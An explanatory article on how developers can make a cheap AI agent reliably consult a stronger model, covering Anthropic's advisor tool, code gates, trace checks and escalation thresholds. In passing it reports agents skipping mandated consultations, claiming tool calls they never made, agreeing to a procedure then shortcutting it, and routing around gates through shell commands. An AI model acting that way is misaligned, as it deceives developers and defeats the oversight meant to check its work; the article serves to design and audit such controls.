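# Making sure an AI agent really calls a stronger model when told to

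## What has to be true for an escalation to have happened

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. More capable models cost more to run, so developers often give most of the work to a cheaper model and instruct it to call a stronger one at certain points, such as before a risky change. The cheaper model is the executor, and it escalates when it asks the stronger model for advice or hands the task over completely. The instruction doesn't guarantee that the stronger model will affect the result, because the executor can skip the call or make it in a way that gives the stronger model no influence.

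Suppose a coding agent that runs on a cheap model maintains a web shop, and its standing instructions include "consult the stronger model before you change the payment code". On 8 July 2026, the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included a similar sample line, "Use plan mode for changes under `src/billing/`" (in plan mode the agent proposes changes before it makes any). A developer asks the web shop's agent to fix a bug that sometimes sends customers the same refund twice. The agent edits the refund function, the tests pass, and the agent reports in its closing message that it checked the change with the stronger model. The developer now has the finished edit, but only the agent's own statement that the check took place.

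### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation from 2026, puts the division of labour in one sentence: the model "never runs anything on its own". An ordinary program around the model, the harness, runs the operation and feeds back the result. For tools on the developer's side the loop goes like this:

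1. The harness sends the model the task and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each call and collects the results.
4. The harness sends a new request that contains the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call, or stops for some other reason such as a length limit.

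The loop doesn't check whether a required call was made. If the executor edits the refund function without consulting the stronger model, the harness processes its tool calls and finishes as usual, without raising an error.

The developer can give the executor the stronger model as another tool in this loop, named `ask_stronger_model`, for example. When the executor calls it, the harness passes the question to the stronger model and returns the answer as the tool's result. Some tools instead run on the provider's servers in their own loop, and the developer's program usually receives the request and the result only after the tool has run. In both cases, the executor gets the tool's description and the text it returns, but not the code that runs in between.

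A sentence in a prompt can therefore only change the odds that the executor writes a certain request. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *LLM-as-Code* that a model samples every decision about what to do next from a probability distribution, including the decision to run "a check that must run before a write", whereas a branch in a program executes whenever its condition holds. If an executor remembers to consult the stronger model 98% of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others, it has only about a two-in-three chance of getting through twenty occasions without a miss. A better model raises the 98% but still doesn't guarantee the call. Their workshop paper doesn't measure skipped calls, but it is hard to dispute the inference from the loop that if the call has to happen every time, some code must refuse to continue without it.

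### Five conditions

For the consultation in the example to have done its job, five things must hold:

1. The executor issued the call.
2. The model that the instruction named answered it.
3. That model received the relevant material.
4. The answer came back before the edit.
5. The executor took the answer into account.

The executor can fail to issue the call because it judges the refund bug to be a one-line fix. It can also lose the instruction when a conversation outgrows the model's context window and the harness has to cut or summarise it. Qi and colleagues point out that a constraint from twenty steps earlier may disappear this way. According to Anthropic, in July 2026 Claude Code re-read the instruction file in a project's root folder after such a summary, but did not automatically restore instruction files from subfolders. A rule about payments in the payment folder's own file could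 therefore drop out halfway through a long task. A program can easily check whether the call was issued by looking for it in the trace, the ordered record of tool calls and results that the harness or server writes. The agent's closing message is not reliable evidence, since agents sometimes report calls they never made. *ToolFailBench* (2026) records answers that begin with "Per" and a tool's name when the trace contains no call to that tool.

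A call can also reach the wrong model. For example, someone might point `ask_stronger_model` at the cheap model during testing and never change it back. The executor would then consult a copy of itself and couldn't tell, because it receives only text. A program can compare the model name in the response with the name in the request, but this check is reliable only if the party reporting the name does so accurately.

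Checking that the request contained the right material is harder. In this kind of arrangement, the stronger model has only the information in the request, which the weaker model usually writes. Suppose the weaker model asks whether it is safe to add a check before issuing a refund, and attaches the refund function. The stronger model says yes. But the bug is in a job that retries failed payments, which the weaker model left out because it did not see the connection. A program can confirm that the request included the proposed edit and every file the edit touches, but judging whether those were the files that mattered requires understanding the bug. The weaker model consulted the stronger one partly because it lacked that understanding.

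An executor can consult the stronger model too late even when it does everything else properly. A model may issue several tool calls in one reply, so it can send the question to the stronger model and edit the refund function in the same group of calls. Anthropic documents that when one call in such a group runs on its servers and another on the developer's machine, the server waits for the developer's results before running its own tool. If the consultation ran on the server and the edit ran locally, the edit would be complete before the stronger model had read the question. The trace would still contain both calls and a good answer, so code can catch the problem only by checking that the answer came before the edit, not just that both occurred.

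Programs mostly cannot check whether the executor took the answer into account. Suppose the stronger model replies that the refund function needs a unique key for each transaction, so that a retry cannot pay twice, and the executor then writes the edit it had already planned. A program can establish that the answer was in the executor's context when it wrote the edit, but this does not show that the answer made any difference. An executor that weighs the advice and rejects it for a good reason has still met the condition, while one that copies the advice into the wrong function arguably has not. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of execution records, draws a related distinction between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a record of the sequence of steps does not separate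 the two.

Some researchers try to move part of this judgement into code. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) notes that an agent can make its tool calls in the required order and still edit too early, before it has established that the change is needed. The paper's system, ECLoop, looks for observations that would justify the repair. In the web shop, the trace might have to show that the agent reproduced the double refund before making the edit. This is a better check than order alone, but someone still has to decide which observations count.

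### Requesting, gating and checking afterwards

Developers can control this in three ways. They can request the consultation, in the prompt or through training. They can gate the edit, so that code outside the model blocks it until a stated condition is met. Or they can let the work proceed and check the record afterwards.

Requests have an effect. Anthropic reports that its models call certain standard tools more reliably than home-made equivalents because training included thousands of successful runs with exactly those tools. But it also says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with written instructions, and it advises developers to use code for anything that must run at a fixed point, such as before every commit.

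*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when a manual prescribes their procedure. It turned manuals from six domains, including airline bookings and hardware purchasing, into 285 tasks with machine-checkable rules about which calls the trace must and must not contain. Six models ran each task five times, including cheap commercial models of the kind used as executors, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% were for a missing call, which included calls made with the wrong arguments, and only 2% were for the right calls in the wrong order. The most common missing calls were lookups that the manual required before an action, which is where the consultation comes in the payment example. These percentages are shares of failures, so they do not show how often agents skip a mandatory step, and none of the mandatory calls was a consultation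 with a stronger model. Still, omission is the first problem to worry about when relying on an instruction.

A firmer instruction can have side effects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) tested a safety prompt that made all seven models safer. With that prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only 4.2% of the actions they had authority to take, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B still carried out 83.3%. The same prompt can produce very different agents, so a developer has to measure its effect. The paper's alternative, a checkpoint in code, reached 100% on all seven models for what the paper calls informed refusals. The design guarantees that figure, which is a strength, but it is not an empirical result and doesn't measure how well the agents worked.

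In the web shop, a gate would intercept every edit to a file in the payment folder and search the trace for an answer from the stronger model to a question about this edit. If it finds none, it refuses the edit and returns a message explaining why, and the executor has to consult before it can proceed. The executor cannot argue its way past the gate, but it may find another way to make the edit. If the gate watches only the editing tool and the executor can also run shell commands, a single command can overwrite the same file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which code blocked 94% of unsafe actions and yet, in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the certainty of such single-study findings as very low. It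 also observes more generally that guarantees at run time cover single steps or short stretches of work. A gate on the payment folder can guarantee that an answer preceded the edit but not that the question was sensible, so an executor that sends "Is this fine?" will pass if the gate only looks for an answer.

Checking afterwards can't prevent a bad edit, but it can stop one from reaching customers if it happens before release. Its advantage is that a person or another model can read the whole exchange and judge whether the stronger model saw the right files and whether the edit reflects its advice. The check has to start from the trace, not from the agent's own statement about what it did. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), models were told to open files one at a time with a particular tool. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten runs, then took a shortcut in every one. The paper has a single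 author, tests older models and draws sweeping conclusions, but the trace is still better evidence because the runtime writes it, while the statement comes from the model being checked. A trace is only as trustworthy as whoever can alter it, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed. One remedy is a receipt, which is a record of the call signed by the party that ran it.

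### When the check itself breaks

If the stronger model's provider is down, the gate has no answer to check, even when the executor consults as it should. A fail-open gate lets the edit through anyway, while a fail-closed gate blocks it until an answer arrives. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry on a public list of software weaknesses, defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. Failing closed is more secure, but during an outage it also blocks urgent work, such as repairing a payment system that is losing money, so a developer may reasonably want a person to be able to override the gate.

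An instruction without a gate fails open by default. When the call to the stronger model times out, the harness returns an error message as the tool's result, and the executor decides what to do next. It may try again, wait, or conclude that it did its best to consult and go ahead with the edit.

Code can fail open without anyone having chosen that behavior. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate in ordinary software, with no AI agent involved, that approved builds for about two weeks while some of its checks never ran. A database had not started properly, so every check that needed it returned an error. On the recorded run, the gate completed neither of its two checks for false alarms and six of its eight checks for consistency, and reported a pass after 48 seconds. It counted violations only among the checks that produced a result and passed if there were none, so checks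 that crashed could not count as violations.

A payment gate can contain the same mistake. If it checks whether the stronger model objected, a dead connection counts as no objection, and the edit goes through. It has to check whether the stronger model answered. Jeon's repair added a third verdict beside pass and violation, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The repaired gate also compared the number of completed checks with the number that the specifications called for. The stricter mode turned on automatically in the automated build and stayed off on developers' own machines, where a missing database was normal. Jeon anonymised the system, so outsiders cannot inspect it, but the faulty rule is simple enough to verify on paper. Jeon also recommends testing any new gate with an input on which every check fails to run. For the web shop, that means disconnecting the stronger model,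 asking the agent to change the refund function, and seeing whether the file changes.

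## Anthropic's advisor tool: asking, reminding and forcing

On 9 April 2026, Anthropic launched the advisor tool, which lets an executor consult a stronger model, called the advisor. The developer adds one entry to the list of tools in a request and names the advisor model in that entry. Anthropic's servers run the consultation, so the developer doesn't need to build a tool like `ask_stronger_model`. The advisor tool was still in beta on 3 December 2026. Its design handles much of what can go wrong after the executor asks for help, but the executor still decides whether to ask.

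### How a consultation runs

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation page as it stood on 3 December 2026, a consultation goes like this:

1. The executor writes a call to the tool `advisor` with an empty input.
2. The server collects the transcript so far: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions, the earlier messages and tool results, and the text that the executor has produced in its current turn.
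3. The server runs the advisor model on that transcript, under a separate system prompt that Anthropic supplies. The advisor has no tools of its own.
4. The server drops the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice, as the result of the call.
5. The executor reads the advice and carries on.

Normally all of this happens in a single request. The developer's program receives one response with the call, the advice and whatever the executor wrote afterwards.

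The executor chooses only when to consult the advisor. If it writes a question into the input, the advisor never sees it. The executor no longer selects what the advisor sees, so the tool largely meets the third of the five conditions, that the stronger model receives the relevant material. But the transcript holds only what the executor has already read. If the executor never opened the job that retries failed payments, the advisor can't see or open that code. It can still notice that nobody has looked at the retries and recommend doing so, which a model shown a single function would be less likely to do.

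The second condition, that the named model answers, no longer depends on the executor, because the developer sets the advisor model in the tool definition. If that model is unavailable, the documented outcome is an error, not an answer from another model. The API also rejects a request if the advisor is less capable than the executor, but it accepts models of equal capability, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore pass this check without configuring a stronger model.

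The executor's output pauses while the advisor runs, so anything the executor writes afterward, including an edit, follows the advice. But if the same reply also calls one of the developer's own tools, that tool runs before the advisor. The server also ensures that the advice enters the executor's context, though the executor can reject it. By default, the advisor tool does not guarantee the first condition, that the executor calls the advisor.

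### What the launch figures measure

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), published with the launch, reports benchmark results from the company's own tests, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the executor, adding the advisor raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, it raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task.

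The programming comparison averages five trials of 300 problems, a decent sample, but the two set-ups differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet alone ran with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking turned off and a special system prompt for coding. Some of the saving and some of the gain may come from those changes. The BrowseComp result for Haiku is easier to interpret, because thinking was off in every run and Haiku did not get the special prompt. Anthropic ran each of the 1,266 BrowseComp problems once.

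Neither result measures how often an executor consulted the advisor when it should have. The closest figures to a call rate are later ones that The Decoder reported from Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, this pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score for 63% of the cost, and the executor called Fable 5 roughly once per task. That average could mean one call in every task, or two calls in half of the tasks and none in the rest. The difference is critical for a developer who requires a consultation before every payment change.

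### Asking and reminding

The tool's built-in description encourages the executor to call the advisor near the start of a complex task and when it runs into difficulty. Anthropic found that without further instructions, executors call the advisor too rarely in some domains, particularly coding. It therefore offers a longer system prompt for coding, meant to produce two or three calls per task. The prompt tells the executor to read the relevant files first, then consult the advisor before writing anything, and consult it again when stuck, when considering a change of approach, and when the task seems finished.

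The prompt includes an instruction for the executor to save or commit its work before the last of these calls, because the session might end before the advisor replies. This is a sensible way to avoid losing work, but in the web shop, committing would put a payment change into the code's history before its final review. A developer who adopts the prompt should therefore make sure that commits aren't automatically released to customers.

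Anthropic also suggests having the harness send a reminder. If a Haiku executor has not called the advisor in its first turn, the harness adds a message before the second turn. The message begins "You have not consulted the advisor yet" and includes a request to call now if the task involves a design decision that isn't obvious or a failure mode the executor hasn't ruled out.

A stronger prompt includes what Anthropic labels a "Hard rule": on each task, the executor must call the advisor before the first file edit or the first command that changes anything. Anthropic describes the rule as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment" and applies it even to one-line edits. It wrote one version of the prompt for Haiku executors that mostly do coding, and a shorter one for Opus executors that consult the advisor too little.

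The effects that Anthropic measured in its own tests depend heavily on the executor and the work:

| Measure | Executor and tasks | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before the second turn | Haiku 4.5 | Up about 7 points |
| Reminder before the second turn | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder before the second turn | Opus | Slightly down |
| Prompt with the "Hard rule" | Haiku, coding | Up about 7.5 points |
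| Prompt with the "Hard rule" | Haiku, browsing (1,266 tasks) | Down about 4 points |
| Prompt with the "Hard rule" | Opus, tasks on which it consulted too little | Up about 7 to 10 points |
| Prompt with the "Hard rule" | Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly flat |

Sonnet called the advisor immediately in 74% of the attempts in which it received a reminder, compared with 98% for Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet's pass rate did not change. A developer who tracks only the number of calls could therefore mistake more calls for better results. In about a quarter of the attempts with a reminder, Sonnet did something else first. It may still have followed the reminder, which asks for a call only if the task seems to need one. But that condition leaves the executor the discretion that a mandatory consultation is supposed to remove.

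Timing explains some of the losses. On tasks where the executor normally made its first call at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor sees only the transcript, which may contain little more than the task at the second turn. Its advice is then generic, and the early call can replace a later, more useful one. On a browsing workload where the executor already consulted the advisor in 86% of cases, the same reminder produced more calls and did no harm. Anthropic recommends first measuring when an executor usually makes its first call, then setting the reminder later than that.

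The "Hard rule" is only a sentence in a prompt, and no code on Anthropic's side enforces it. The figures in the table are pass rates on tasks, and Anthropic doesn't report how often executors obeyed the rule. The figures also don't isolate the rule's effect, because the prompts contain other advice about when to consult the advisor. The version Anthropic tested also lacked the current exemption for commands that only read files.

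An executor could follow this wording exactly and still change the payment code without advice. The rule covers only the first edit of a task, so an executor could consult the advisor, correct a log message, and later rewrite the refund function without asking again. The rule also allows the advisor call and the edit to be sent in the same turn, in which case the edit may run before the advisor does. A developer who uses the prompt for the web shop should at least rewrite the rule so that it names the payment folder and requires the advice to arrive before any edit there. A narrower rule would also avoid some of the needless calls that Anthropic saw when Opus applied the general version to tasks whose first step required no planning.

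*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, gives a small example of what executors do when they may consult an advisor but don't have to. Its agent decides car insurance claims under a long manual and can approve a claim, deny it, send it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. Lehrburger ran ten claims with known correct decisions twice through each set-up. Haiku 4.5 got 11 of the 20 decisions right alone and 16 with Claude Opus 5 as the advisor. Claude Sonnet 5 at its lowest effort setting got 17 right alone and 16 with the advisor.

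Twenty decisions are far too few to rank the set-ups, and Lehrburger warns that results varied from run to run. The executor was correct on the claims where it consulted the advisor. Its wrong decisions were on borderline cases for the supervisor or the fraud unit, which it settled without asking. Lehrburger explains that recognising a hard case requires the judgement that the cheaper model lacks. The tutorial recommends tying the consultation to an easily checked outside signal, such as the size of the payout or a range of fraud scores. In the web shop, the file path could be that signal. The developer then needs a way to make the signal trigger a call.

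### Forcing the call

The API lets developers force a tool call through a setting called `tool_choice`. Anthropic's *Define tools*, in its version of 13 November 2026, lists four values. With `auto`, the default, the model decides whether to call a tool. With `any` it must call one of the available tools, with `tool` it must call the one the developer names, and with `none` it can't call any. When the developer forces a call, the API writes the start of the model's reply, so the model begins inside a tool call and can't answer in ordinary text instead.

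In the web shop, the harness could detect when the executor first opens a file in the payment folder and send the next request with `tool_choice` set to the advisor. The executor's reply would then start with a consultation. The harness would have to switch back to `auto` afterwards, or every later reply would also start with a consultation. The harness would control when the executor consults the advisor, regardless of whether the executor considers the bug trivial.

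Forcing the call is the only method Anthropic describes for the advisor tool that guarantees the first condition, and it does so for only one response at a time. The harness has to choose that response in advance. If the executor makes its edit earlier than expected, for instance through a shell command that the harness doesn't recognise as touching a payment file, the forced call comes too late. Forcing a call also doesn't prevent the edit; that requires code that blocks the file write until the advisor has answered. The call can also fail, for example because the advisor is overloaded, which leaves the executor without advice even though it made the required call.

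Forcing the call also reduces quality, because every model that accepts a forced call skips its usual thinking and goes straight to the tool. This matters less for a call with an empty input than for a complicated database query, since the executor has nothing to compose. But the advisor reads the transcript up to that point, and when the call is forced, the executor can't set out its plan first. A developer can reduce this problem by letting the executor state its plan in one response and forcing the call in the next.

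The more serious limits concern which models and settings allow forcing at all. Some Claude models have manual extended thinking, in which the developer explicitly turns on the reasoning phase. The API returns an error if a request combines this with a forced call, but adaptive thinking doesn't cause that error. On 13 November 2026, however, six models rejected forced calls under any thinking setting: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted them.

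Anthropic introduced the restriction with Claude Fable 5.1. Its notes on upgrading from Claude Fable 5 list the loss of forced tool use among the changes that break existing programs. Anthropic explains that these models always think before they act, and that a forced call would skip the thinking. The model would then reason inside the arguments of the tool call and fill them in badly. That is a fair reason for most tools, but it hardly applies to the advisor, whose call has no arguments. The API rejects forced advisor calls anyway, because the restriction applies to the whole model, with no exceptions for particular tools. Claude Fable 5.2, which became available on 9 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, is also on the list of models that reject forced calls.

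In place of forcing the call, Anthropic advises developers to state in the prompt when the tool applies. It says that Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions "reliably", but gives no rate. If a developer upgrades without removing the forced setting, the API rejects the whole request with an error. Deleting the setting and adding a line to the prompt clears the error, but the call is then no longer guaranteed, and nothing in the program will alert the developer to this later.

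The coding agent Claude Code has its own support for the advisor, which Anthropic described as experimental on 24 October 2026. Users can choose the advisor model and can write "consult the advisor before you continue" in a prompt, but no setting forces a call or limits the number of calls.

### When the advisor doesn't answer

When a call to the advisor fails, the server returns an error code in place of the advice, the executor continues without advice, and the request still counts as a success. Anthropic lists seven such codes, for causes that include a rate limit, a lack of capacity, a timeout and an unavailable advisor model. A rate limit on the executor, by contrast, makes the whole request fail. A harness that checks only for failed requests therefore won't detect that the advisor is missing.

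Some of these errors are most likely on long tasks, which are the ones developers want an advisor for. If the transcript exceeds the advisor's context window, the call returns an error. A call can also return an error if it exceeds a cap on the number of calls, which a developer might set to control costs. The sample code in the launch post allows three. The cap applies to a whole turn, which can span many requests because a request that only returns tool results continues the same turn. An agent that works on the refund bug without a new message from the developer may stay in one turn throughout. If it uses all three calls to find the cause, its call about the payment edit returns an error, and it makes the edit without advice.

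The advisor also shares its rate limit with all other direct calls to the same model, so a burst of traffic elsewhere in the web shop's systems could leave the coding agent unable to call it. To cap advisor calls across a whole conversation, Anthropic suggests counting them and removing the advisor from the list of tools once the cap is reached. The prompt may then still contain an instruction for the executor to consult the removed tool.

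*Claude Code's Hidden Advisor Tool*, by Schmalbach, an independent developer, describes such failures in a test of Claude Code 2.1.139. When Schmalbach asked for an "opus" advisor, Claude Code chose Claude Opus 4.7, which returned an overload error in the runs with a Sonnet executor. Explicitly naming Claude Opus 4.6 instead solved the problem. With Haiku 4.5 as the executor, Claude Code left the advisor out and recorded this in its debug log. By 24 October 2026, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 among the models that could use the advisor in Claude Code.

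On that date, the advisor could still go unused without warning in other ways. Claude Code checks whether the advisor ranks at or above the main model before it sends a request, and the API then checks the pairing again. If the API refuses, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor. Anthropic says the user then sees no error and gets no advisor calls. The refused advisor stays off until the user clears or compacts the conversation, even if the user switches to a main model that would suit it.

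The advisor can also be missing because the user has disabled telemetry, which stops Claude Code from fetching the flag from Anthropic that turns the feature on. If the user requests an unsuitable advisor when starting an ordinary session, Claude Code usually fails closed by exiting with an error. In a background session, where strictness is needed more because nobody is watching, it starts without the advisor.

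When the executor calls the advisor, Claude Code displays a line reporting that the advisor reviewed the conversation, declined to advise, or was unavailable, with an error code in the last case. Refusals are easy to overlook when designing a check. After a refusal, the executor has called the right model and that model has received the transcript and replied, but the developer still has no second opinion on the refund function. A user who wants to know whether a consultation took place therefore has to look for the line confirming a review, because there would also be no error message if no advisor had been involved at all.

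### Checking a response for a completed consultation

A developer who uses the API directly can automate this check, because the server records each stage of a consultation in its responses. Anthropic's sample code for the reminder sets the variable `advisor_called` to true if it finds a call to the advisor in a response. This is enough to decide whether to send a reminder, but not to confirm that the advisor gave advice, because the code also counts calls that ended in an error. The release gate that Jeon described has the same flaw.

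Suppose that the web shop's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 as its advisor, which is the pair in Anthropic's own example. To establish that a consultation took place, a program would go through these steps:

1. Find a block of type `server_tool_use` with the name `advisor`, and note its identifier. This shows that the executor attempted to consult.
2. Find a block of type `advisor_tool_result` with the same identifier. This shows that the attempt came to an end.
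3. Look at the type of the content inside the result. The types `advisor_result` and `advisor_redacted_result` contain advice, while `advisor_tool_result_error` contains an error code.
4. In the usage data, find an entry of type `advisor_message` and compare its `model` field with the configured advisor, here `claude-opus-5-5`.

Anthropic bases its bill on the usage data. To detect an advisor call there, the program has to read the detailed list (`usage.iterations`), because the totals leave out the advisor's tokens. In the documentation's example, the executor wrote 89 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), the advisor then produced 1,612, and the executor added another 442. The total at the top is 531 output tokens, which counts only the executor's.

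The log of Schmalbach's successful run contained a call to the advisor with an empty input, a result with readable advice, and a usage entry that named `claude-opus-4-6`, with 61,741 tokens in and 1,039 out. The large input count suggests that the model received a long transcript rather than a single question. (If the developer has turned on caching for the advisor, part of the input appears under cache reads instead.) The run also shows that developers can check for a consultation in Claude Code, at least in the version Schmalbach used, when a script captures its output as structured data. The run with the advisor cost about $0.69, against $0.44 without it, and Schmalbach judged its answer somewhat sharper.

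In Anthropic's examples, a usage entry includes the model's name but not the call's identifier. If a response contains two consultations, a program can match each call to its result exactly, but it can match the usage entries only by their count and order. This matters little if the developer keeps the same advisor throughout, but someone who changes advisors mid-conversation should log the configured model with every request.

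The second step on the list takes some care, because a result may arrive in a later response than the call. Suppose the executor asks for advice and edits the refund function in the same reply. According to Anthropic's *Server tools* (version of 23 November 2026), the server returns the reply at once, with both calls but no advice, and gives `tool_use` as the reason for stopping. The program can tell that the consultation is pending only because the call's identifier has no matching result. The advice arrives at the start of the next response, after the edit has run.

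A check of the complete record afterwards will find a call, a matching result, real advice and the right model, so all four steps will succeed even though the edit came first. If a rule requires advice before the edit, the program must also check that the result arrived before the executor wrote the call that edits the file. Checking the position of the advisor call isn't enough, because the call may come first in the reply and still run last. A harness that looks for unmatched identifiers before it runs anything can refuse the edit in time.

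A call can also remain pending because the server pauses a long turn. The response then ends with the reason `pause_turn`, and the harness continues the turn by sending the conversation back unchanged, with the advisor still in the list of tools. The server then runs the pending call, although the turn can pause again. If the harness gives up instead, the call never runs. Anthropic's sample code allows ten responses per task. If the tenth ends in such a pause, the loop finishes with `advisor_called` set to true even though the advisor never received the transcript.

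Even a completed result may contain only part of the advice. Anthropic lets developers limit the length of the advisor's output. In its tests on hard reasoning tasks, the lowest permitted limit, 1,024 tokens, cut off about 10% of the answers, and a limit of 2,048 cut off almost none. These tests had only 40 runs per setting. The result includes the reason the advisor stopped only if the developer has set a limit. The program can then treat any value other than the normal `end_turn` as an incomplete consultation.

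The developer often can't read the advisor's advice. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the advisor, the server returns the advice encrypted. The developer's program must send it back unchanged with the next request, and the server then decrypts it and places it in the executor's context, where the executor can read it. All the steps of the check still work, because they depend on the result's type and not on its text. But nobody at the web shop can later compare the edit with the advice or see whether the advisor objected to the edit. The executor may summarise the advice in its closing message, but that would again be the executor's own account.

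Developers who need to read the advice can choose an advisor that returns plain text, such as Claude Opus 4.8. An executor like Sonnet 5 can be paired with it, though it is an older model. This may be a good choice for payment code, because a reviewer who can read the exchange can check whether the advisor ever discussed the refund function. If the advice is encrypted, the reviewer can learn from the record only that a consultation finished and which model Anthropic billed for it.

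## Who decides that help is needed: the model or an outside router

A program can detect when a rule such as "consult the stronger model before you change the payment code" applies. Developers often write a looser rule, such as "escalate when you are unsure", because they can't list in advance every task that will be too hard for the cheap model. The cheap model then decides for itself whether it needs help. If it edits the refund function without asking, the trace can't show that it broke the rule, because it may have been confident in a wrong fix.

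To follow the looser instruction well, an executor needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right and a suitable threshold below which help is worth its cost. Models vary widely in both, so some developers leave the decision to a second model or to a fixed rule in the program that forwards the executor's requests.

### The break-even point

Suppose the web shop's agent has a fix ready. Releasing a wrong fix would cost the shop $20 in staff time, and getting help costs $5, including the delay. If the fix has a 70% chance of being right, releasing it without help has an expected cost of $6 (30% of $20), so the agent should escalate. At 80%, the expected cost is $4, so the agent should release the fix. The two options cost the same at 75%.

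Let p be the chance that the executor is right, L the cost of a wrong result and c the cost of help. Escalating is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L > c, that is, when p < 1 − c/L. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 75% if an error costs four times as much as help, and 95% if it costs twenty times as much.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use this rule as their benchmark and prove that it has the lowest expected cost as long as the estimate of p is accurate. An executor that overestimates its chances by ten points escalates only when its true chance is below 65%, instead of 75%. The agent with a 70% chance would then carry on, accepting an expected loss of $6 to save $5.

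### How eight models chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make binary predictions about recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a side check. In the first turn, a model received the case with a hint about how predictable it was, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan, and made its prediction. In the second turn, it chose between acting on that prediction and escalating to a human.

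The hints let the experimenters separate how readily a model escalates from how it estimates its own accuracy. They compared cases with different stated accuracies and calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. A model with a high threshold escalates even when it is probably right.

The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini, so a model's size doesn't predict how readily it asks for help. The calculated threshold was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On the fitted line, these models would escalate more than half of their cases even if they were given a hint that success was certain.

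Each threshold comes from a straight line fitted to results that were often uneven, so small differences between thresholds mean little. The prompt in this part of the experiment also included no information about costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But a developer who replaces the executor with another model from the same family and keeps the instruction "escalate when you are unsure" could get far more or far fewer escalations than before.

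The models also often overestimated their own accuracy. To measure this, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same escalation rate and treated it as the model's estimate of itself. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, but their estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

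GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but the average hid large errors. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method can misjudge confidence because it infers it from behaviour. If a missing hint makes a model more cautious for some other reason, the method counts that as lower confidence.

The next step was to tell the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the rule:

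| What changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| A sentence about the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the answer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither stating the costs of an error and a consultation nor adding reasoning did much alone. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, which cancelled the gain. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others, but the gain from combining the two changes is large for both models. A developer who has to rely on an instruction should therefore state both costs and leave reasoning switched on.

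Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked even better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. After this training, it made 98.3% to 100% of its decisions correctly, including on films, which the training had left out.

This result depends on the hint. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It still got about 84% of decisions right across all the cost ratios, because the exact accuracy hardly matters when the ratio is very high or very low. But when an error cost four times as much as help, it got only 48% to 68% right. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. In the web shop, the executor gets no hint about how likely its refund fix is to work,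 so it would have to estimate this itself, which these models did badly.

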